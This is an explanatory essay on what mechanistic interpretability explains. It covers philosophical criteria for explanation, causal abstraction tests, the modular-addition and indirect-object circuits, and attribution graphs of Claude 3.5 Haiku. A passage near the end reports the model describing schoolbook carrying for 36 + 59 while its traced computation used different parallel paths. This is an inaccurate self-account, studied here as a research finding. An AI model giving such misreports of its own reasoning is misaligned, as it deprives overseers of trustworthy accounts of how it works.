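# What interpretability methods explain: circuits, feature dictionaries, counterfactual prediction and analogies to human thought

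## What it means to explain a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Programmers choose the network's layout, but a training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them in small steps until the network does well on many examples. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained to predict how a text continues. Interpretability researchers study how a trained network arrives at its outputs, and those who work on mechanistic interpretability do this by examining the steps of the computation inside it. They have produced circuits (subsets of the network's parts that carry out particular tasks), long lists of features (patterns in the numbers the network computes internally that seem to stand for something) and comparisons to human thinking. Whether any of these explains the network depends on what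 an explanation is required to do.

Anyone who has a copy of a model can read every weight (GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion of them) and can have a computer repeat every multiplication exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this already yields an explanation of a sort. If a network f turns the input x into the output y, a full record of the arithmetic is a formal proof that f(x) = y. They call this the straightforward explanation and grant that it is usually a poor one, because it is neither short nor illuminating. Unlike scientists in most fields, who look for the mathematics behind what they observe, interpretability researchers already have the mathematics and run experiments to find out what it amounts to.

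### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and one short prompt is enough to introduce the parts: "The capital of France is".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there are five, if each word makes one token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and from then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The computation passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it:

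new vector = old vector + what the attention heads write + what the feed-forward block writes

Attention heads move information between positions. At the position of "is", a head computes how much weight to give each position up to that point, then combines information from them using those weights. A head that puts most of its weight on "France" can carry information about France to the end of the sentence. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Paris" gets the highest probability.

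A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input, so they change with the input, while the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Because layers add to the residual stream, the final vector is a sum of their contributions, apart from some rescaling. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single head contributed.

To test whether a component affects the output, researchers stop the computation partway, change an activation, and let the rest run. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the score for "Paris" then collapses, the component may have mattered for this prompt, or the zero may have disrupted the later layers because they never receive a zero there in normal operation. Using an average reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

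Activation patching is a gentler intervention. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", saves the activations, then runs "The capital of France is" and replaces one activation with the saved one from the same place. If the answer changes to "Rome", that activation carried information about the country, and later layers used it. To measure the change, let d be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". In an invented example, d is 6 on the French prompt, −6 on the Italian one, and −3 on the French prompt after the patch. The patch has moved d by 9 out of a possible 12, or 75% of the way. Patching at "France" before the first layer replaces the word itself, and patching at the last position after the last layer replaces the answer, so both must score 100%. Patches between these extremes are more interesting because they can show where the information moves from one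 position to the other.

### Describing, predicting, explaining

Tools like these make it easy to produce true statements about a model, but many of those statements only describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook entry, which may be accurate about a species' appearance and still explain nothing that a biologist wants explained. The statement "This head usually attends to country names" is the same kind of description.

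It is possible to predict something without explaining it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine a seaside town where, if a shark attack is reported, one can predict with 85% confidence that ice cream sales will be above average that day. The two are correlated because hot weather brings out both swimmers and ice cream buyers. Someone who mistook the correlation for an explanation would wrongly expect shark nets to reduce ice cream sales.

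A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property from a model's activations, such as whether the prompt concerns a European country. The probe may be right nearly every time even if the model doesn't use that information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property, which a probe can establish. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it worsens performance. Third, the model must be able to misrepresent, which means that patching in the activation from another input should predictably lead it to treat the current input as having a property it lacks. Only the first condition concerns correlation, and a researcher has to intervene on the model to check the other two.

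Someone can predict a model's output perfectly without being able to explain it. Running the model on a prompt always gives the right prediction, as long as the model and the procedure for choosing tokens are fixed, but it doesn't show why the model produces that output.

### What philosophers have asked of an explanation

Woodward's *Explanation* describes the view that framed the debate in the mid-twentieth century, that an explanation is a sound deductive argument with a law of nature among its premises. On this view, a metal rod expands when heated because all metals do. The arithmetic record of a network's run is also a sound deduction, though it contains no law of nature. Many philosophers wanted something other than a deduction, because in the case of the rod it is more informative to learn that the atoms vibrate more vigorously when hot and so sit further apart on average.

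That second answer describes a mechanism. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In DNA replication, the double helix unwinds, the exposed bases bond with complementary bases, and after several more stages there are two helices. In a diagram such as A → B → C, the arrows stand for the activities that explain the change, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say what activity an arrow stands for. In the prompt about France, the entities are heads, feed-forward blocks and vectors, and the activities are operations such as copying from one position to another. A diagram of the twelve heads that matter most, with no account of what each one does, would show the entities but few of the activities.

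Philosophers have long disagreed about how much detail an explanation should include, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) reports. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels opening and closing in the cell membrane but omitted the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. Carl Craver therefore counts it as a sketch of a mechanism, while his critics hold that leaving details out can improve an explanation, or at least do it no harm. Because a network can have billions of weights, interpretability researchers have to side with the critics at some point, but they can still disagree about which details were safe to omit.

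James Woodward (1997) proposed another test, which is whether an explanation can answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions by showing how the outcome would change if the conditions it cites changed. The shark attack example fails this test. The change must be an intervention, meaning that it affects the outcome only through the condition being changed. Descriptions of mechanisms often pass. Machamer and his co-authors note, for example, that one can infer from the mechanism of protein synthesis what would follow from altering a single base in a stretch of DNA. But a result can also pass without identifying a mechanism. A randomised trial may establish that a drug causes recovery, and so answer what would happen without the drug, while leaving its mechanism of action unknown. Similarly, a plain ablation result can show that removing an attention head makes a model's answer worse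 without showing how the head contributes.

Unlike biologists, researchers who study neural networks can answer any what-if question about their subject by changing the prompt or an activation, running the model and reading off the result. If explanation consisted only of answering such questions, the weights would explain everything, and the puzzle at the start would never have arisen.

The weights lack a useful kind of brevity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's account of explanation as compression, in which a person understands a set of observations when they have something shorter from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. For example, an equation and the starting conditions can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions over an hour. Purely random data can't be shortened this way, and there is nothing in it to understand.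 Compression alone is not enough, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A person must also be able to work with the shorter version. Combined with Woodward's test, this gives a fairly demanding standard, which requires a compact account from which a person can work out what would happen under changes without running the model each time.

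A compact explanation of a network could be written in more than one vocabulary. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse any information-processing system, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to neural networks.

- The computational level states the problem the system solves and why its strategy suits it. For the example prompt: supply the capital of the named country, because that is how such sentences continue.
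- The algorithmic level states the procedure and the form in which the system holds its information. Perhaps the early layers retrieve a bundle of facts at the word "France" and a later head carries the capital to the end of the sentence. Or perhaps a head carries the country's identity across first, and the later layers look up the capital there. Both would print "Paris".
- The implementation level covers the physical realisation: matrix multiplications, and the chips that perform them.

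Researchers know almost everything about a network's implementation and can often guess the problem it solves. Most work in mechanistic interpretability tries to find the algorithm. Patching can help distinguish between the two explanations of the France example, since they place the capital at different positions in the middle layers.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

On this basis Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a definition. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

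A *model-level* explanation concerns the network itself, which takes in tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. It leaves out the software around the network that picks a token, calls tools or feeds the output back in. They acknowledge that this is a limitation, because people use whole systems. When an assistant works through many rounds of written reasoning, or several models work together, explaining a single pass through the network may leave most of the interesting behaviour unexplained.

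An explanation is *ontic* if the things it mentions exist in the network. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes steps and causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether.

An explanation is *causal-mechanistic* if it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but isn't causal-mechanistic, because it gives no steps.

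An explanation is *falsifiable* if it yields predictions that could turn out wrong. This definition comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). They also distinguish how well an explanation fits the data its makers already had from how well it fits data that arrived later. The fit to later data matters more for what-if questions.

*Explanatory faithfulness* is a standard for how good a valid explanation is. For inputs from a stated distribution D, the intermediate values that the explanation gives for each layer should closely match the activations that the model computes there. Earlier work often required only behavioural faithfulness, meaning that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. An explanation that matched the model's outputs but put the capital's name in the wrong place would be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

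The word "ontic" brings philosophical assumptions with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that each network has one ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structure, which researchers are trying to recover. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without holding that one of these is the real level, and Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. The two positions are closer than they look, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the precision its user needs. But a researcher who believes there is one right explanation has a reason to worry when two explanations of the same behaviour both pass the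 tests, while a pluralist may not.

### Must there be something to understand?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that we should expect a network that generalises to have an explanation a person could follow. A network that does well on data it wasn't trained on has picked up regularities, and regularities make compression possible, so the network has structure to find. A network trained on randomised data can memorise its examples but learns nothing that applies to new ones. They support this with a version of the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that if a theory kept predicting new observations but were nowhere near the truth, its success would be a miracle. They argue that it would likewise be a miracle if a network predicted well while its internal variables corresponded to nothing in the world.

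To show that humans can understand these explanations, they need a further assumption, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, it holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant kind; in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. The threat to the principle is what they call alien concepts, which a machine relies on but no translation could convey to a person. They give no argument for the principle and present it as a conjecture that the field can't do without.

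Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right not to claim more, because a network can be structured and still be far from understandable. They suggest that a human-readable explanation should be relatively short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters. But a length equal to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.9 would meet that condition, and for GPT-3 it comes to about 13 billion symbols. The no-miracles argument also leaves room for networks that are hard to understand. Good predictions are evidence that a network tracks something real, but weaker evidence that it does so by a tidy method, since thousands of shallow rules of thumb, each right most of the time, could also predict well without a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics.

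So each explanation needs its own evidence. Their example of an explanation that matches its network layer by layer comes from a small model trained on modular arithmetic, which Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered in 2023. They concede that other published explanations fit less well, and that a model's performance changes noticeably when researchers replace part of it with the explanation of that part.

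### The case for understanding the whole system

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) approach explanation out of a concern for safety. They criticise what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy in explainable AI, where each method answers a narrow question for a particular user. One well-known method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to an AI classifier's behaviour to show which features of the input weighed most in a given decision. Other methods show people who received an unfavourable algorithmic decision which changes to their data would have produced a different one. Kästner and Crook agree that these methods are useful, but argue that nobody can combine their answers into an account of how the system works. Without that account, nobody can anticipate what the system will do in a new setting, and there are far too many possible inputs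 to find out by testing.

Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a handwritten label reading "phone" stuck to it. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, and a method that highlights the label as important doesn't explain why the label outweighs the fruit. Researchers who examined the inside of the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding makes the mistake easy to explain and gives a reason to expect that other labels will cause it too. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine the same weakness in an airport weapons scanner.

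To remedy this, they propose studying networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers break a behaviour down into sub-functions (decomposition), find the parts that perform them (localisation), and where possible rebuild the mechanism to see if it works (recomposition). Their most detailed example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. A group of neurons across five early layers of the network, with some 50,000 parameters, detects curves. Olah's team used synthetic images to rule out the possibility that the neurons had only learned a few specific curved objects. One of the team then used the explanation to set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, and it responded much as the original did.

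These are good examples, but they support a narrower claim than the conclusion. The CLIP example depends on one fact about some of the neurons, and the curve work covers one function in the early layers of a vision model, so neither explains a whole system. They do show that partial knowledge of a network's internals can be useful on inputs nobody had tried, which is perhaps the more practical lesson.

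Kästner and Crook answer three objections. The first is that 175 billion parameters are too many. They reply that researchers look for patterns, that the same patterns recur across a network, and that software can do some of the searching. The second is that humans may lack the necessary concepts. They answer that scientists regularly invent new ones, and that the history of the life sciences gives little reason to expect structure that humans can't understand. The third is that decades of the same approach have not explained the brain. They reply that networks are easier to study, because researchers know a network's architecture, training data and every connection, and can carry out any experiment on it with complete precision. These replies make the attempt reasonable, but how far researchers can break a given network down into understandable parts is, as Kästner and Crook say, an empirical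 question.

### Questions to put to an explanation

An explanation of a neural network needs a target behaviour, a specific thing the model does on a stated set of inputs. "How the model names capitals" is a far broader target than "how the model completes this sentence for twenty European countries", and it is easy to mistake evidence about the narrower target for evidence about the broader one. Defining the target also means specifying how precise the explanation must be, because one that is good enough for roughly steering a model may be too imprecise to support a guarantee about its behaviour.

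A neural network can be explained in terms such as heads and neurons, features, the steps of an algorithm, or words borrowed from human psychology. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, observes that mechanistic explanations stop at whatever components the practitioners of a field regard as unproblematic. Biologists have long experience to guide that choice, but interpretability researchers often disagree about what the components are. An explanation in terms of features can therefore be no better than the case for treating those features as components.

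An explanation of a neural network can answer two kinds of what-if question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions divides more finely. An input counterfactual changes the prompt, for example by asking what the model would answer if the sentence named Burkina Faso. An internal counterfactual keeps the prompt and changes an activation, for example by asking what the model would answer about France if the vector at "France" in the tenth layer came from the run on the Italian prompt. A researcher might know which parts of the model carry the country's identity, and so be able to answer the internal question, without knowing whether the model would name the right capital for Burkina Faso. Running the model settles either kind of question, so the test of an explanation is whether someone who has it can predict the answer beforehand.

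## Circuits: tracing how an output is computed

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a target behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) represents the network as a graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of neurons and E is the set of weighted connections between them. It defines a circuit as a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C), with V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E. Some researchers instead use features or whole attention heads as nodes, and a behaviour that looks simple with one kind of node can look complicated with another.

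A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network, so identifying them isn't enough to determine what the circuit would compute alone. Researchers often run the whole network while holding everything outside the circuit at its average value, and count the result as the circuit's output. The circuit's measured performance therefore depends partly on the values they substitute.

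### Starting from components or from an algorithm

One way to find a circuit is to identify the components that affect the output and interpret them afterwards. A researcher patches or ablates each attention head in turn, keeps the heads for which this changes the answer, and then examines what they read and write. The search may find a dozen important heads that nobody can interpret.

The other way is to start with an algorithm that could produce the behaviour and look for its intermediate steps among the activations. Researchers can easily find the algorithm they hope to find, so this approach needs a strict test. Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed one in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a set of activations, and changing those activations affects the network's output in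 the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's output.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it adds the first two and then the third:

s = x + y
output = s + z

The test goes as follows.

1. Pick the activation that supposedly holds s, perhaps the residual stream at one position in a middle layer.
2. Pick two inputs. Let the base be (1, 2, 3), whose answer is 6, and the source (4, 5, 6), for which s = 9.
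3. Work out what the algorithm would output on the base if s were 9. It would output 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on the source and save the activation. Then run it on the base with the saved activation in place of its own, and see whether it outputs 12.

This swap is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction made beforehand. When the prediction is wrong, the output can still indicate what the activation holds or whether the network uses it. If the activation held only the first number, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the finished answer, the output would be 15, and if the network ignored the activation, the output would stay at 6.

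One match could be luck, so the researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The abstraction is exact only if the accuracy is 100% for every variable and every combination of variables.

The score depends on which pairs of inputs are tested. With (2, 1, 6) as the source, s is 3 in both inputs, so the algorithm's answer stays at 6 and even an irrelevant activation would pass the test. A high score applies only to the inputs tested, and a different algorithm may score just as well.

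### Addition on a circle

Clock arithmetic is the behaviour researchers have come closest to explaining completely. On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do such sums on a 113-hour clock. The network had four attention heads and a feed-forward block of 512 neurons. After training on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, it could answer nearly all of them correctly.

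It does this by turning numbers into angles. On the 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 5 becomes 150° and 9 becomes 270°. They add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, so the sum wraps round to 2 without any extra step.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on a circle. To add two angles in this form it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

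cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The cosine and sine of 150° are −0.87 and 0.5, and those of 270° are 0 and −1. The first identity gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives 0 + 0.87 = 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°. In the trained network, the attention heads and the feed-forward block compute approximations of these products.

The last step scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The right answer scores 1 because that angle is zero. On the 12-hour clock, where the right answer is 2, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, while 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. But on a 113-hour clock, the right answer's neighbours are only 3.2° away and score above 0.998, which is too close to 1 for a confident choice.

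The network avoids this problem by using several circles, each with a different angle per hour. Suppose the 12-hour clock had another hand that moved 150° per hour. On that hand's circle, the answer 2 still scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number. The 113-hour network uses five circles, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies.

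Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. They first examined the embedding, the table that turns each number into a vector. Any such table can be written as a sum of waves, and one without structure would need all 56 possible frequencies. The network's table has only six non-negligible frequencies, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five. They then examined the matrix that converts the neurons' activations into scores. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, reproduce the matrix with an error of less than 0.55%. The cosine and sine of the sum explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along those directions, so the network has already done the addition by that point.

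Most individual neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, the network's accuracy didn't change and its loss, the measure of error that training minimises, rose by 3%. Removing any key frequency from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing all the other frequencies reduced it by 70%. Erasing the ten directions made the network perform worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

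A stripped-down version of the network does the task better than the full network. The sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores, and the remainder seems to be mostly noise for this task. But the network does compute that remainder, and the explanation leaves it out.

The explanation in terms of circles adds little to our ability to predict how the answer would change with the input, because anyone who knows that the network adds correctly can already do that. It helps much more in predicting the effects of changes inside the network. It shows which parts of the scores one could delete without harm and which deletions would ruin the answer. It also implies that replacing the coordinates of 5 with those of 6 on every circle would increase the answer by one.

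Nanda and colleagues can also partly explain why training produced this circuit, which is rare. The network memorised its examples during about the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between then and pass 9,400, it gradually developed the circle method, though it still performed poorly on new sums. They detected this by deleting the key frequencies at intervals during training and finding that the network depended on them more and more, even for sums it had memorised. From pass 9,400 to about 14,000, the network lost the memorised answers and its performance on new sums suddenly improved. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues attribute it to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours solutions that work with smaller ones. The jump never occurred without weight decay or a similar constraint, and they could not predict when it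 would occur.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the same method in an image-generating model that learned modular addition on pictures of numbers, again using periodic features and trigonometric identities. But networks can add correctly without using exactly this circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism. Networks without attention also used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than one-layer transformers did.

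According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a transformer that had learned multiplication on the same kind of clock was turning it into addition. Multiplying two powers of a number adds their exponents, and on a 7-hour clock every number except zero is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. (The ordinary product is 12, and 12 − 7 is also 5.) Researchers had been able to examine every weight of such networks but missed the algorithm because they used the wave analysis that suits addition, which made the networks appear to use every frequency. When the numbers were reordered by exponent, the network's embedding became sparse and its neurons fell into clear groups.

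### Choosing between two names

A network that only adds is easier to analyse than a language model such as GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text, and its 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) serve many purposes. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object.

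Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. They set out to explain this gap, which covers only part of what the model does. The right name received an average probability of 49%, so about half went to other words.

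A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in seven classes that together do something similar. The "S" in one of the class names below stands for the subject, here John.

| Class of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The word after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" from the word before |
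| Duplicate token | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | The second "John" | Gives the same signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | The final "to" | Reads the signal and makes the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | The final "to" | Attends mainly to "Mary" and raises the score of that name |
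| Negative name mover | The final "to" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | The final "to" | Takes over if researchers knock out the name movers |

They worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything that comes later, while path patching changes only what the head sends to a chosen destination, such as the final scores or another group of heads. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, where no name repeats and there is no right answer. If replacing a head's activations makes the gap between the scores shrink sharply, the head must have been sending that destination something useful.

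Three heads had a large positive effect on the scores directly. To check whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Tracing further back, they found the four S-inhibition heads, and then the heads that detect the repeated name.

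The signal between these heads could have been the name itself ("avoid John") or a place in the sentence ("avoid the fourth word"). Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in activations from sentences where only one of them differed. Changing the position information in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads reduced the gap by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping the position reduced it by less than 8% as much. These heads mostly pass along the position of the first "John", which nobody could have learned from the model's answers alone.

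These experiments are close to interchange interventions in which the variable is the position of the repeated name. But Wang and colleagues reported the change in the gap rather than the share of swaps that led to the predicted name.

They proposed three criteria for judging the circuit as a whole. F is the average gap between the scores, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit with a set of heads K knocked out.

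*Faithfulness* requires the circuit's performance, F(C), to be close to the full model's, F(M). The model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 lower, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same components are removed from both, so F(C∖K) should be close to F(M∖K) for every set K within the circuit. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. An explanation that included only one of them would be perfectly faithful, but it would wrongly imply that the model fails when that circuit is removed, since the model could still use the other.

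When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit. They suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that disables parts of a network at random, but they didn't test this. Even with the backups included, a search found sets of heads K whose removal from both the circuit and the model left the two differing by 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences.

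*Minimality* requires every head to matter in at least one setting. Every head met this requirement, though for some the effect was as little as 1% of the original gap.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit with no backup or negative name movers. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, so the worse explanation would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone. They found what it was missing only in the tests with knocked-out heads.

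Researchers can use the circuit to predict the effects of some internal changes, such as making the pointer lead to the other name. Predictions about other internal changes are much less reliable. In the failed completeness tests, the circuit wrongly predicted what the model would do without certain heads. The circuit also supports predictions about changes to the input that put new names and objects in the same kinds of sentence. Wang and colleagues used it to design harder sentences, but the model's behaviour on those involved attention patterns they hadn't analysed.

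The circuit also doesn't explain how the model comes to expect a name. Wang and colleagues fixed each head outside the circuit at its average output over sentences from the same template, which preserves the information that a name belongs in the gap. They left every feed-forward block running. The model can still do the task when most of these blocks are removed one at a time, but not when all of them after the first layer are removed together. So the 26 heads explain how the model chooses between two names, but they rely on other parts of the model that nobody has explained.

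An explanation of the average gap also doesn't show when the model will go wrong. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small completed only 79.7% of the prompts correctly, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported. The figures may differ because of the prompts or the scoring. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the model ranked the right name above the wrong one, even if it ranked some other word above both.

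### Attribution graphs

The study of GPT-2 small took a lot of manual work to explain one narrow behaviour, and current models are far larger. Many of their neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a model neuron by neuron. In response, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built a substitute for the model from parts that are easier to interpret. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) then applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

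The substitute has features in place of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. A cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns to reproduce the blocks' outputs while keeping only a few features active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's block and all later ones. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.

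By itself, the substitute is a rough copy. When Ameisen and colleagues measured this on a smaller, 18-layer model, their largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. (They excluded easy prompts by using only those on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.) To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a corrected version, called the local replacement model. It adds error terms that make up the difference between the features' output and the original's, and it reuses the original's attention patterns from that prompt. The corrected version is built to match the original's output exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

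With attention fixed, the effects of features on one another add up. If an active feature has the value 2 and its connection to a later feature has weight 1.5, it contributes 3 to the later one. An attribution graph records these contributions, from the words of the prompt through the features to the predicted token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them. An automatic procedure removes the least influential, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes and reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. The remaining graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then label features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar features by hand.

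For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the simplified graph has a path from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also has a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues tested the middle step on the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it uses the intermediate step. Similar swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

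### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method on the sum 36 + 59 and found two main parallel paths. One uses features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 to estimate the answer as "near 92". In the other, which works out the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which in turn activates one for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95. Ameisen and colleagues divide the size estimate further, into a low-precision and a medium-precision path.

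The features for particular combinations, such as 6 and 9, act like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show that the model needs an intermediate step like this because a single layer of features can't go straight from the two digits to their sum. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose that one feature were active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but for no sum other than 5. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same four numbers. If the first two totals are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be too, and the feature would wrongly be active for a sum of 4 or 6. This limitation comes partly from the transcoder, which shares it with the model's neurons.

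Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of particular features. Reversing the "ends in 6" features made the last-digit path collapse but left the size path mostly intact, and the model output 98. They note that this is as if the remaining 9 had been added to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91. So the graph was a good guide to which path would break but a poor guide to the resulting answer. Even 98 is hard to derive from the two-path summary, because the number ending in 8 that is nearest to the size path's estimate of about 92 is 88.

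The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that does not look like a sum. In one example, the model had to predict the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume would have appeared in 1960. The year is the sum of 1959 and 36. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is better evidence than another two-digit sum would have been, because it shows the same component doing the same calculation in a different setting. Researchers still do not know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

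Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had found the answer to 36 + 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school. When they traced the computation behind its answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to add and to describe addition separately. It learned the descriptions by imitating explanations in its training text, and nothing in training required them to match how it adds.

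The separation between the paths is stronger evidence about which account is right than the 98, since a model that carried digits and mistook the 6 for a 9 would also give 39 + 59 = 98. In school addition the tens depend on the carry, so damaging the ones should disturb the tens, but in these experiments it mostly didn't. An incomplete graph can't rule out some carrying elsewhere in the model, but the model's explanation looks wrong as a description of the main method.

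### How far to trust the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases they estimate that the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They describe the cases as existence proofs. Each case shows that a mechanism can occur in this model, but not how often it does.

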